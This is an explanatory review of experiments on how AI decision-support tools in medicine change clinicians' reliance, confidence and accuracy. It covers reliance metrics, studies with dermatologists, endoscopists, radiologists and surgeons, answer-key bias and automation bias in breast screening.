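# Effects of AI decision support on clinician confidence and patient safety

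## What the tools do and how their effect on a judgement is measured

A decision support tool is software that gives a clinician a finding, prediction or recommendation about a particular patient and leaves the decision to the clinician. Hospitals have had simple ones for decades, such as drug interaction warnings, and most of those follow rules that people wrote. The newer tools use machine learning. Developers fit a statistical model to many past images, records or texts, and the model then produces an output for a new patient.

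Such a tool affects the patient through the clinician's decisions. A surgeon may ignore accurate advice, so that it does nothing for the patient, or catch the tool's mistake before it does harm. Experiments can measure how often clinicians catch a tool's mistakes and accept its corrections, but the results depend a good deal on how the experimenter counts them.

### Kinds of tool

A brief from AHRQ, the US federal agency for healthcare quality research, describes the clinician's role shifting from making decisions to reviewing software output. Its examples are a tool that flags lung cancer on a radiograph, one that warns of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) and one that drafts a message to a patient.

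The lung cancer tool is an image reader that marks suspicious areas on a chest film with a box or coloured patch, often with an estimated likelihood of cancer beside it. The radiologist still has to decide whether a mark covers a tumour, an old scar or the end of a rib, and whether to order a CT scan. She also has to search the rest of the film, because an unmarked area may still contain a cancer.

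Risk scores use a patient's record to estimate the probability of an outcome. A surgeon planning a bowel resection might see an estimated 12% risk of death within 30 days. The surgeon still has to judge whether the operation is worth that risk to this patient, what would happen without it, and whether something absent from the record, such as how frail the patient looked walking into the clinic, should raise the estimate.

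An alert adds a trigger to a score of this kind. The sepsis tool runs in the background and warns a nurse or doctor when the estimate crosses a set threshold. The clinician, who did not ask for the warning and is usually in the middle of something else, decides whether to examine the patient, start treatment or dismiss the warning.

Language models answer questions in prose. Chanda, Wies and colleagues built one for dermatology called CORA (*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, 2026). It searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports, then writes an answer with citations. The physician has to judge both whether the answer is right and whether the cited passages support it.

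Surgical overlays are outlines or colours that software draws on live video from a camera inside the body. During keyhole removal of a gallbladder, the surgeon might see green over tissue that is probably safe to cut and red near the bile duct, where a wrong cut can cause lasting injury. She decides within seconds where to put the instrument, and she rarely states what she would have done without the colours. The standard experiment depends on that statement, so it is hard to use with overlays.

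### Trust, confidence and reliance

Experimenters have to distinguish between trust, reliance and confidence, which people tend to mix up in everyday speech. Trust is the clinician's stated belief that the tool is dependable, and researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. Reliance is whether she adopts a given piece of advice or keeps her own answer. Confidence is how sure she is of her final decision.

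Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is an action. They write that trust tends to raise reliance, but that people can follow an adviser they distrust because they have nothing better, or override one they generally trust because a particular piece of advice looks wrong. A high score on a trust questionnaire therefore cannot show that clinicians are using a tool well. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reach the same conclusion from a review of 22 experiments, because people can report high trust in a system simply because it tends to agree with them.

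People's confidence can also rise when their accuracy does not. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 27 people abstract pattern puzzles in three stages. Participants answered alone, then saw an AI system's answer, then saw an explanation of it. At each stage they could revise both their answer and a confidence rating from 1 to 5. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer and stayed about the same, at 48.8%, after the explanation. Average confidence barely changed when they saw the answer (from 3.66 to 3.61) but rose to 3.81 after the explanation. The study was small and used puzzles rather than clinical cases, but the result is reason enough not to treat confidence as a measure of accuracy or of calibration, which is the match between confidence and accuracy.

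Reliance is the behaviour that reaches the patient. The advice can be right or wrong, and the clinician can accept or reject it.

| | Clinician accepts the advice | Clinician rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Tool is right | Correct answer | Under-reliance, if the clinician's own answer is wrong |
| Tool is wrong | Over-reliance | The tool's error stops here |

Over-reliance includes cases where a clinician misses something because the tool did not flag it. Some writers attribute over-reliance to automation bias, a tendency to favour automated advice over contrary evidence. Counting how often clinicians accept wrong answers cannot establish this cause, because a clinician may have weighed a wrong answer carefully and found it plausible.

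### The two-step experiment

The table does not show what the clinician would have decided without the tool. Suppose a dermatologist mistakes a melanoma for a harmless mole, and the tool then also classes it as harmless. Her final answer matches the tool's wrong advice, but the tool did not change it. If she had first recognised the melanoma and then changed her mind because of the tool, the tool would have caused the missed diagnosis. An experimenter who records only final answers cannot distinguish between these two cases.

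The remedy is to ask twice. The clinician records an unaided judgement, sees the tool's advice, and then gives a final answer. Schemmer and colleagues took this sequence from older research on how people use human advisers, and they built a pair of measures on it. With three steps that can each be right or wrong, there are eight possible patterns. In four of them the tool merely confirms the clinician's first answer, and Schemmer and colleagues set these aside, since nobody can observe whether a person who ends where she began was relying on the tool or on herself. The other four are disagreements, and they yield two proportions:

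Relative AI reliance = cases in which the clinician switched to the tool's right answer ÷ all cases in which the clinician was first wrong and the tool right

Relative self-reliance = cases in which the clinician kept her own right answer ÷ all cases in which the clinician was first right and the tool wrong

Ideally both would be 100%. Either figure is close to meaningless on its own, because a clinician who adopts every piece of advice scores 100% on relative AI reliance and zero on relative self-reliance, while one who never looks at the tool scores the reverse.

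Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments and found that 20 used a two-step or multi-step design. Twenty also used lay people as participants, often crowd workers on tasks outside their expertise, so results from practising clinicians deserve more attention than their number suggests. These designs require a first answer before the advice appears, whereas much clinical software shows its output together with the image. Writing down a first answer may make people think harder or make them keener to defend it. Either effect would probably lead them to accept less advice than they would in ordinary work.

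### What 223 dermatologists did

*Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest clinical use of these measures described here. The researchers recruited dermatologists in 2023, mostly through one email to the members of the German professional association, and analysed the answers of 223, who had an average of about 15 years in the specialty. Each dermatologist rated 24 images of skin lesions on a slider from 0 (definitely benign) to 100 (definitely malignant). A second slider then showed the tool's assessment, and the dermatologists could change their own rating.

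No real tool was involved. The researchers composed the advice so that it was wrong on 5 of the 24 images, which they picked at random, and they told participants beforehand that the system was 80% accurate. The advice came without reasons. Together the dermatologists made 5,352 decisions:

| First answer | Tool's advice | Final answer | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | 139 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 1,245 |
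| Right | Wrong | Right | 487 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 82 |
| Right | Right | Right | 2,847 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 543 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 3 |

The top two rows contain 1,384 cases in which the tool could have corrected a mistake. The dermatologists accepted the correction in 139 of them, a relative AI reliance of 10.04%. In the 569 cases where their first answer was right and the tool's advice was wrong, they kept their answer 487 times, a relative self-reliance of 85.6%.

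The dermatologists' accuracy barely changed, rising from 63.9% (3,422 cases) before the advice to 64.9% (3,476 cases) after it. Accuracy rose by about 3 points where the advice was right and fell by about 7 where it was wrong. It still rose overall because right advice was nearly four times as common as wrong advice. A dermatologist who had copied the tool every time would have been right in 79% of cases.

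The scoring used by Küper and colleagues probably lowers the 10% figure for relative AI reliance. They counted a slider position as correct only if it fell clearly on the proper side, and treated everything near the middle as wrong. A dermatologist who moved from 20 to 55 on a malignant lesion, a large shift towards the truth, therefore counted as having rejected the advice. But the researchers also calculated how far each person moved as a fraction of the distance to the tool's position, which needs no cut-off, and the average was only about a tenth. This shows that the dermatologists were reluctant to follow the advice, at least in a web survey with no patient, history or explanation of the advice.

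Dermatologists who reported more trust in the system on the questionnaires moved further towards its advice, though trust accounted for only about 6% of the variation between people. They also had higher relative AI reliance and lower relative self-reliance, meaning that they accepted more of both the good advice and the bad. Raising trust in a tool would therefore probably lead to more errors as well as more corrections.

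The choice of denominator matters at least as much as the scoring. Under what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, over-reliance is any wrong final answer that follows wrong advice, whatever the person thought first. Applied to the table above, that definition gives 625 failures out of 1,115 pieces of wrong advice, or 56%. Counting only dermatologists who started out right, the same data give 82 out of 569, or 14%. Most of the 625 failures came from dermatologists who were already wrong and whom the tool confirmed in their error. Ten of the 22 reviewed experiments, broadly the earlier ones, used the traditional definition, so their rates are not comparable with those of the newer ones.

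Physicians behaved quite differently with another tool and task. In the experiment with CORA, 46 physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, read the system's answer with its sources, and could then revise their own. Chanda and colleagues report a relative AI reliance of 64.3% and a relative self-reliance of 64.6%, and accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians accepted most of the useful corrections but also abandoned about a third of the right answers that CORA contradicted. The self-reliance figure rests on only 48 cases and has a wide margin (51% to 78%). It is unclear which difference between the studies produced the contrast. CORA gave reasons and sources, while the German dermatologists saw only a position on a slider. The CORA questions were also verbal, and their multiple-choice format left no way to remain undecided.

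### What the rates amount to

In an invented example of how the two rates combine, a clinician and a tool each judge 1,000 cases with two possible answers. The clinician alone is right in 80% of them and the tool in 90%. Their errors are independent, so the tool is no more likely to fail on the cases that the clinician finds hard.

The clinician is wrong in 200 cases, and the tool is right in 90% of those, so there are 180 cases to gain. She is right in 800, and the tool is wrong in 10% of those, so there are 80 to lose. The change in the number of correct answers is then

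net gain = (cases to gain × relative AI reliance) − (cases to lose × (1 − relative self-reliance))

At the dermatologists' rates, using the tool leads the clinician to get about 18 more cases right and about 11.5 others wrong that she would have got right alone, a net gain of roughly 6.5 in 1,000. Her accuracy improves by less than one percentage point, although the tool alone is ten points more accurate than she is.

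| Assumption | Gained | Lost | Net change per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatologists' rates, tool 90% accurate | 18 | 11.5 | +6.5 |
| Dermatologists' rates, tool 85% accurate | 17 | 17 | about 0 |
| Half of useful corrections accepted, self-reliance unchanged | 90 | 11.5 | +78 |
| Rates from the CORA experiment | 116 | 28 | +87 |
| Clinician always adopts the tool's answer | 180 | 80 | +100 |

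The tool in the second row is 85% accurate, which is still better than this clinician, but at the dermatologists' rates it does not help her. Readers cannot see this if the developer publishes only the tool's own accuracy.

In the third row, the clinician resists bad advice as well as before but accepts half of the good advice instead of a tenth. That change gains about 72 cases. Perfect resistance to bad advice, with acceptance of good advice still at 10%, would gain fewer than 12. On these assumptions, under-reliance loses far more cases than over-reliance.

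The last row favours always following the tool only if the tool is as accurate as advertised. If its accuracy fell to 75% in a new hospital, with different scanners or different patients, a clinician who always followed it would get 50 fewer answers right than if she had worked alone. A clinician with the dermatologists' habits would get about 14 fewer right. Relying more on her own judgement limits a clinician's losses when the tool does badly, but it sacrifices many correct answers when the tool is good.

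The example ignores cases that the clinician and the tool both get wrong. In the data of Küper and colleagues, the simulated tool was wrong in 28% of the cases that the dermatologists first got wrong and in 17% of those that they first got right. This overlap removes the same number of cases from the pool to gain and the pool to lose. If the pools were 140 and 40 instead of 180 and 80, the dermatologists' rates would give a net gain of about 8 cases and the CORA rates about 76. The example also gives every case equal weight, although leaving a melanoma untreated and taking a biopsy of a harmless mole are very different mistakes.

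### When a tool moves the threshold

A clinician reading a scan acts when her suspicion passes a certain threshold. A tool that marks many areas can lower that threshold without making her any better at telling a cancer from a scar. She will then find more cancers but also call back more healthy people.

Researchers describe a clinician's accuracy with sensitivity, the share of diseased patients she flags, and specificity, the share of healthy patients she clears. Suppose a radiologist has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% when working alone, and 86% and 85% with the tool. Under the usual statistical model of detection, she has become more willing to flag patients as diseased, but her ability to tell diseased patients from healthy ones has not changed.

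Whether that shift raises or lowers her overall accuracy depends on the proportion of patients in the sample who have cancer. Among 1,000 patients of whom 100 have cancer, she finds six more cancers and raises 45 more false alarms, so her accuracy drops from 89.0% to 85.1%. In a test set where half the images show cancer, the same shift raises accuracy from 85.0% to 85.5%. (These figures are also invented.) An experiment with a balanced set of images could therefore show a small benefit from a tool that would lower accuracy in a screening clinic. The lower accuracy might still be worth accepting if a missed cancer is harmful enough and the follow-up test harmless enough, which can't be judged from an accuracy figure alone.

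Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance have the same limitation, because both combine false positives and false negatives. A clinician who accepted nearly every suggestion of disease and almost no suggestion of health would have a moderate average. Separate rates for the two kinds of advice would show this pattern, as would sensitivity and specificity measured with and without the tool. If sensitivity and specificity both rise with the tool, it has done more than shift the clinician's threshold for diagnosing disease.

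### Who decides what was right

Both did rise in a crossover experiment by Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), reported in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*. The participants were 51 Hungarian high-school students with no medical training, so the results can't be used to estimate how often doctors over-rely on AI. The study is useful because it shows how changing the answer key affected its conclusions.

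Each student judged 50 knee radiographs for osteoarthritis twice, once alone and once with an AI classifier, at least four weeks apart. The researchers first scored the answers using the images' labels in a public repository as the reference standard. The classifier matched those labels on 35 of the 50 images. With the tool, the students' sensitivity rose from 67.2% to 72.4%, their specificity from 53.6% to 58.2%, and their accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3%, a statistically significant improvement.

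Then a board-certified radiologist and two radiology residents graded the same images without seeing the labels, and settled their disagreements in a meeting. On a scale from 0 (no arthritis) to 4 (severe), the panel graded 23 of the 50 images as 1, which means doubtful. It also found arthritis in five images that the repository listed as healthy. On the 27 images that the panel considered unambiguous, accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 80.8% with the tool, and the gain was no longer statistically significant in the main test. Most of the original benefit had come from the doubtful images, where the classifier, which had learned from the same repository's labels, steered students towards the repository's answer.

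Measured over-reliance halved, from 15.6% of the judgements made with the tool to 7.8%, although the students' judgements themselves had not changed. Leaving out the 23 doubtful images brought the rate to 11.4%, and rescoring the remaining 27 by the panel's grades brought it to 7.8%. On three images, the panel agreed with the classifier that arthritis was present, so 101 judgements previously counted as over-reliance became correct acceptances. But on two others, the panel found arthritis that both the classifier and the repository had missed, so 51 acceptances previously counted as correct became over-reliance.

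The percentages are also smaller than the more common definition would give, because Baltay and colleagues divide by all judgements made with the tool. The common definition divides only by the judgements in which the tool was wrong, which gives about 52% under the repository's labels and 35% under the panel's.

The researchers also tried keeping all 50 images and classifying the doubtful ones as either all healthy or all diseased. Counting them as healthy gives 354 acts of over-reliance, about 14% of judgements, and most of these are acceptances of false alarms. Counting them as diseased gives 533, about 21%, and all of these are acceptances of missed diagnoses. The same decisions can therefore give over-reliance rates of 8%, 14%, 16% or 21%, and opposite conclusions about which error the students were prone to, so they don't show that published rates are about twice too high. The panel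 is also not clearly the better judge, because its members' independent readings agreed only modestly on whether arthritis was present (a kappa of 0.38, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

Any weakness in the answer key carries over into a published over-reliance rate, mostly through the hard cases, where a tool has the most room to change a clinician's mind. The concern is greatest when the tool was trained on the same labels later used to score its users, because a clinician who rightly overrules it is then counted as mistaken. The risk is smaller where a biopsy can settle the answer. It is larger for a surgical overlay, because no laboratory test shows where the safe zone of a dissection ends. Surgeons draw that line on recorded video, and another group of surgeons might draw it elsewhere.

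## What AI advice does to clinicians' confidence

A clinician's confidence can affect the patient even when the diagnosis stays the same, because it influences how hard anyone looks for a mistake. A surgeon who is sure of a diagnosis goes ahead and operates, while one who has doubts may order another scan or ask a colleague. If a tool makes a clinician more accurate, her confidence should rise too, since fewer of her decisions need checking. If it raises only her confidence, as the explanations did for the puzzle-solvers in Cohen and colleagues' study, she makes as many mistakes as before and checks fewer of them.

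### Calibration and discrimination

The simplest measure of calibration is average confidence minus average accuracy. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial, calls this the over–under index. It runs from −1 (complete underconfidence) to +1 (complete overconfidence). A clinician who reads 100 scans, gets 70 right and is 70% sure on average has an index of zero. If she gets 73 right with a tool but is 85% sure on average, she is more accurate but overconfident, with an index of +0.12.

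If she is 70% sure about every scan, her index is zero, but her confidence doesn't indicate which 30 she got wrong. Discrimination is how much surer she is when right than when wrong. A colleague who also gets 70 right, but is 79% sure of those and 49% sure of the other 30, has the same average confidence and the same index of zero, but her discrimination is 30 points. If this colleague asks for a second opinion on the scans she doubts most, she will catch many of her errors. Barone, Selvaggi and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, also separate this ability from a person's general tendency to report high confidence.

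In most clinical studies, clinicians rate their confidence on a scale such as 1 to 5. A clinician who chooses 4 out of 5 isn't claiming to be right 80% of the time, so the index can't be calculated properly from these ratings. The ratings do show whether confidence and accuracy moved together, and whether clinicians were surer of their right answers than of their wrong ones.

Calibration may also affect how much a clinician gains from a tool. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, analysed data on 227 radiologists who read X-rays with AI assistance. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those with a smaller gap between confidence and accuracy improved more with the tool. This is only an association, but it makes sense that clinicians who know when they are likely to be wrong would take advice when they need it.

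### General practitioners and a fictitious tool

An early experiment shows that clinicians' confidence can fail to match their accuracy. Micocci, Borsci and colleagues (2021), in *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, showed 50 British general practitioners pictures of ten skin lesions, each with a short patient history. The GPs gave a diagnosis, a plan and a confidence rating, then saw the output of an invented AI tool and could revise all three. The tool was right about eight lesions and wrong about two, one benign and one malignant.

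| Lesions | Tool's advice | Correct diagnoses before | Correct diagnoses after | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five everyday lesions | Right | 73.6% | 86.8% | +12.7 points |
| Three that were hard to interpret | Right | 37.5% | 54.0% | +1.5 points |
| Two that the tool misclassified | Wrong | 46% | 22% | +5.7 points |

On the everyday lesions, the GPs' confidence rose almost exactly as much as their accuracy. On the two lesions the AI misclassified, correct diagnoses fell by 24 points and correct management plans fell from 54% to 25%. Confidence rose by 5.7 points on these lesions, but the rise was not statistically significant, so wrong advice may not have made the GPs any surer. Their calibration got worse either way, because many switched to a wrong answer without becoming less sure. Even if their confidence had not changed, the gap between confidence and accuracy would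 have grown by 24 points.

The hard lesions showed the opposite mismatch, with the GPs' accuracy rising by 16.5 points while their confidence hardly changed. Perhaps their confidence depended more on how clear-cut the picture looked than on the tool's advice.

The result for wrong advice comes from two lesions, and three quarters of the GPs had less than five years' experience. The GPs also knew they were in a simulation and that their mistakes wouldn't harm patients.

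In most later studies, average confidence rose with AI support. It went from 3.9 to 4.2 on a six-point scale in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, a 2025 study of primary care physicians and medical students. *The value of deep learning-based computer aided diagnostic system* (2023) reports larger increases for rib fractures on CT, from 3.69 to 4.32 out of 5 among interns and from 4.11 to 4.54 among senior doctors. Confidence did not change in *Assessing workflow impact and clinical utility of AI-assisted brain aneurysm detection* (2025), but that study had only two readers. These averages don't show whether confidence rose on correct or incorrect answers.

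### Endoscopists with and without the tool

Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, studied confidence in individual decisions about Barrett's oesophagus, a condition in which the lining of the lower gullet changes and can become cancerous. Twenty-two endoscopists, four of them experts in the condition, judged 96 videos for early cancerous change and rated their confidence from 0 to 9. The AI tool marked suspicious tissue with a coloured heatmap. Each endoscopist watched half the videos first without the tool and then with it, and the other half in the reverse order.

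The endoscopists' confidence rose when they had the tool and fell when the researchers took it away, but their accuracy did not fall. They may have remembered what the tool had marked the first time, which would have preserved their accuracy even though they felt less supported. Experts were more confident than non-experts with and without the tool.

The decisions that endoscopists changed after seeing the tool's output are the most informative:

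| Change of diagnosis | Cases | Confidence without the tool | Confidence with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| From wrong to right | 91 | 3.44 | 4.23 |
| From right to wrong | 31 | 2.80 | 3.77 |

The endoscopists were less sure in the cases where they went on to make a harmful change. Roser and colleagues suggest that the same videos were difficult for the tool. Its heatmap stayed steady in 82% of the successful corrections but in only 37.5% of the harmful changes, and it flickered in many of the rest. An endoscopist could in principle have taken her own doubt and the flicker together as a reason to be careful.

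The tool seems to have reduced that doubt whether the change was helpful or harmful. Confidence rose by 0.97 points after harmful changes and by 0.79 after helpful ones. Only the second rise was statistically significant, but with 31 harmful changes the study could easily have missed a real effect. The four experts ended up slightly more confident after harmful changes (5.10) than after helpful ones (4.94), although those averages come from only 10 and 17 cases.

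The endoscopists also rejected a good deal of correct advice. Of the 1,034 decisions that Roser and colleagues classified, 165 (nearly 16%) ended in a wrong diagnosis although the tool was right. Their counts give a relative AI reliance of 36% (86 of 240 cases) and a relative self-reliance of 71% (50 of 70).

Relative AI reliance was 28% among the experts and 38% among the others. Roser and colleagues suspect that the experts relied more on their own judgement because they were more confident. That is plausible, but with four experts the difference could equally reflect the habits of one or two people.

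### What agreement is worth

A clinician has some reason to feel more confident when a tool's answer matches hers. In the earlier invented example, the clinician was right in 80% of 1,000 cases and the tool in 90%, with independent errors. Their answers matched in 740 cases and were both right in 720 of those, so her answer was right 97% of the time when the tool's answer matched it. In the 260 cases where their answers differed, her first answer was right in only 80, or 31%, so she should switch to the tool's answer in such cases, or at least become much less sure of her own.

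Agreement between a clinician and a tool is weaker evidence that both are right if they tend to make mistakes on the same cases. In the example with overlapping mistakes, only the tool is right in 140 cases and only the clinician is right in 40. They agree on the other 820 and are both right in 760 of those, or 93%. If the tool made exactly the same mistakes as the clinician, it would always agree with her, and its agreement would be no evidence that she was right.

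In the Barrett's trial, endoscopists' first answers were more often right when they matched the tool's. If the task is treated as a yes-or-no question, 640 of the 724 first answers that matched were right (88%), compared with 70 of the 310 that differed (23%) and 69% of all first answers. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Clinicians initially disagreed with the tool in 499 of 1,300 assessments. In those cases, their final diagnosis was right 95.9% of the time when they accepted the tool's answer and 31.7% of the time when they rejected it.

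Clinicians are often justified in becoming more confident when an AI tool agrees with them. Those who treat its output as evidence would also become less confident when it disagreed with an answer they kept, whereas those who simply find it reassuring would become more confident whatever it showed.

Radiology residents mostly became more confident with AI advice in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026). Ten residents in Romania, with 3 to 12 months' experience of breast imaging, read mammograms of 223 breasts. They gave each breast a BI-RADS category (a standard scale, used here from 1 for normal to 5 for highly suggestive of cancer) and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Four weeks later they saw the same images again, along with their first answers and the output of a commercial AI tool.

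The residents changed the category in 216 of 2,230 readings (9.7%) and their confidence in 429 (19.2%), raising it in 372 and lowering it in 57. In 325 readings they changed only their confidence. When Cîrlig and colleagues asked why, the residents attributed 271 of these changes (83.4%) to trusting the AI over their initial judgement and only 18 to the tool pointing out something they had overlooked.

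The share of residents' readings with a confidence of 4 or 5 rose from 70.0% to 81.3%. Some of this extra confidence was probably deserved. Among breasts that two expert radiologists placed in category 4 or 5, for which doctors usually consider a biopsy next, the residents' detection rate rose from 72.0% to 82.3% with no increase in false alarms. Exact agreement with the experts barely changed, from 46.6% to 47.6%, but that measure gives confusing categories 1 and 2 the same weight as missing a suspected cancer.

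The 83.4% is also weaker evidence of blind trust than it seems. Residents had to choose between three reasons: an overlooked finding, trust in the AI over their initial judgement, and "other or unclear". Residents who felt more confident because the tool had confirmed their reading had no option for that, and trust in the AI was the closest. No group read the images a second time without the tool, so part of the rise in confidence may have come from looking again.

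The clearest sign that AI advice can make clinicians more confident without making them more accurate comes from a very small study. In the preprint *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested software that highlights signs of autism in a child's medical notes and suggests a diagnosis. Twenty-one clinicians, about half of them still in training, each judged four real cases, two with the software and two without. Their confidence, on a scale from 0 to 2, averaged 1.33 with the software and 1.09 without it. Their accuracy was 57% with it and 67% without it. Neither difference was statistically significant, although the difference in confidence came close (p = 0.058).

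Clinicians were about as confident when the software was wrong (1.40) as when it was right (1.31). Those who had not finished training accounted for most of the overall rise in confidence. Their confidence rose from 0.70 without the software to 1.15 with it. They made four decisions with wrong advice and got all four wrong, but still reported an average confidence of 1.25.

One would expect that pattern if the software reassured people whether or not it was right, but only ten decisions in the whole study involved wrong advice. The researchers had also accidentally left a sentence stating the diagnosis in the notes for one of the two children the software misjudged. The study justifies running a larger one but can't settle much by itself.

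Some experiments cannot detect whether an AI's agreement raises confidence. In the procedure described in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (2026), participants rated their confidence, saw the AI's conclusion, and went straight to the next case if it matched their own. They gave a second rating only after revising a diagnosis, so any confidence they gained from agreement would have gone unrecorded.

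### When doubt is useful

AI advice can also make a clinician's doubts more informative. In *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments*, Ruffle, Mohinta and colleagues (2025) gave 11 consultant radiologists the difficult task of predicting whether a tumour would light up on a brain scan after the patient was injected with a contrast agent, using only scans taken without it. Each radiologist read 100 scans with and without an AI model, and the later contrast scans were the reference standard.

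The radiologists' accuracy rose from 69.8% to 74.3% with the model, and their average confidence rose from 6.88 to 7.23 out of 10. Their confidence in correct answers rose from 7.09 to 7.61, while their confidence in wrong answers fell from 6.39 to 6.12, widening the gap from 0.70 to 1.49 points. A radiologist who sent her least certain cases to a colleague would therefore have passed on a larger share of her errors when using the model.

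Several things may explain why this study had better results than the others. The model alone was right in 82.4% of cases, well above the radiologists, so both its agreement and its disagreement were informative. The radiologists were experienced, and they were doing a task they normally leave to the contrast scan, which may have made them more willing to doubt themselves. The improvement was still limited, since an average confidence of 6.12 for wrong answers gives little warning of an error.

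Clinicians are also more open to the tool's advice when they are unsure, whether the advice is right or wrong. The mammography residents changed their category, their confidence or both in 77% of readings where their initial confidence was at the lowest level, and in 5% where it was at the highest. In the Barrett's trial, clinicians' initial confidence was especially low in the cases where they made harmful changes. Unsure clinicians are the most likely to need advice, but they are also poorly placed to notice when it is wrong. A sensible precaution would be to get a second human opinion when an unsure clinician disagrees with the tool, though none of these experiments tested this.

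### Surgeons' own confidence

There appears to be no published experiment in which surgeons rated their confidence in the same decisions with and without AI advice. In their review of language models in surgery, Barone and colleagues had to draw much of their evidence on how clinicians use AI advice from physicians working through written cases, and they describe this evidence as only indirectly relevant to surgical decisions. Measurements of confidence are also scarce outside surgery. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* (2026), a systematic review, found one experiment that measured trust directly and no controlled measure of confidence in the others.

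Research on surgeons' self-assessment without AI gives a little background. Barone and colleagues describe a study by Porto and colleagues in which 40 first-year residents removed gallbladders from pigs and rated their own performance. Residents in the bottom quarter of outside assessors' marks overestimated themselves, while those in the top quarter underestimated themselves. Part of this pattern could be an artefact, because a resident who got an unluckily low mark could land in the bottom quarter and look overconfident even if her self-rating was accurate.

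The closest thing to a measurement of AI's effect on clinicians' confidence comes from Ishibayashi, Inaki and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence–based anatomical recognition improves surgeon decision-making during robotic gastrectomy*. Twenty surgeons watched recordings of robotic stomach cancer operations, some with an AI overlay marking the anatomy, and stopped each video once they were confident they had found the common hepatic artery, which surgeons need to locate during the dissection. They stopped 9.5 seconds sooner on average with the overlay. The stopping time measures how quickly they became confident enough to act, which arguably matters more in an operating theatre than how they would rate their confidence on a questionnaire.

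The surgeons found the right artery every time, with and without the overlay, so on these videos they became confident faster with it and lost no accuracy. But because nobody made a mistake, the results can't show whether the overlay also makes surgeons confident when they are wrong. The experiment did not include the important case, in which the overlay marks the wrong vessel.

Surveys of surgeons usually measure their trust in the tool. In *Are we developing the right intraoperative AI assistance?* (2026), 40 of 53 surgeons (75.5%) said they would be confident relying on clinically validated AI during an operation. The ratings that surgeons gave in a trial of AI guidance for pituitary surgery also measured trust.

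In *Virtual reality volumetric rendering versus cross-sectional imaging for pancreatic cancer resectability assessment*, a randomised pilot study without AI advice, surgeons rated their confidence in their decisions about 12 patients with pancreatic tumours on a scale from 1 to 7. Those using virtual reality averaged 4.85, against 6.32 for those using ordinary scans. This suggests that new technology can lower surgeons' confidence as well as raise it. Researchers studying surgical AI could easily collect the same ratings after each decision, provided that they also included some cases in which the tool was wrong.

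## Why clinicians accept wrong advice

Most experiments with deliberately wrong advice have involved radiologists and hospital physicians, because researchers can check their answers against a biopsy, a later scan or an expert panel. These clinicians made more mistakes when the tool was wrong. The reasons are harder to establish, but they affect the choice of remedy, because telling clinicians to look more carefully won't help those who looked carefully and still found the wrong answer plausible.

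### False marks and missing marks

Human-factors researchers call it an error of commission when a clinician acts on a false recommendation, and an error of omission when a clinician misses something because the tool did not flag it. A surgical overlay could cause an error of commission by colouring the bile duct as safe to cut, or an error of omission by leaving an unusual artery uncoloured.

A clinician can check a false mark by looking at that spot, but to catch something the tool missed, she has to do the full search of the image that the tool was supposed to save her.

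Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested how ten readers from the British breast screening programme responded to both kinds of error. The readers had a median of 14 years' experience. They judged 60 mammograms without AI and, six weeks later, the same 60 with a commercial AI tool. The researchers chose cases on which the tool would often fail. It missed the cancer in 14 cases and marked something in 14 women who had no cancer.

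For the 14 cancers that the tool missed, readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without the tool to 39% with it. A typical reader therefore found about ten of these cancers alone and only five or six with the tool. But in the 14 healthy women whom the tool wrongly marked, median specificity rose from 21% to 39%, so readers recalled fewer of them for further tests when they used the tool.

The tool's suspicion scores may explain that odd second result. The tool scored each mark from 0 to 100 and displayed every mark that scored 10 or more. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one normal mammogram with three false marks, two scored at 35 and one at 10. Six of the ten readers had wanted to recall this woman when they read alone, but only two did with the tool. A reader who was already worried about an area could reasonably have found a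 low score reassuring.

With the tool, readers recalled fewer women in both groups. Some of the lost sensitivity may therefore reflect a higher threshold for recalling anyone. The study also can't rule out an effect of reading order, because the unaided reading always came first.

### Less searching

The most direct explanation for omissions is that clinicians search less when they have a tool. Taib and colleagues tested this by tracking readers' fixations, which are pauses of the eye on one spot. On cancers that the tool missed, readers made 0.44 fixations per second with the tool and 0.47 without it. On false marks, their fixations were slightly shorter with the tool (0.54 seconds against 0.56). The researchers attribute the missed cancers to reduced search effort, and add that readers' eye movements did not change when the tool was right (Hall, 2026, *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation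 Bias*).

The drop in the rate of fixations fits that explanation, but at 6% it is too small to account by itself for the loss of nearly half the detections. Because the rate is an average over the whole reading, it could hide a larger drop in unmarked areas if readers stopped looking there. Readers could also have looked straight at a tumour and dismissed it because the tool had not marked it. Counting how often a reader's gaze landed on the missed tumour would distinguish between these two possibilities.

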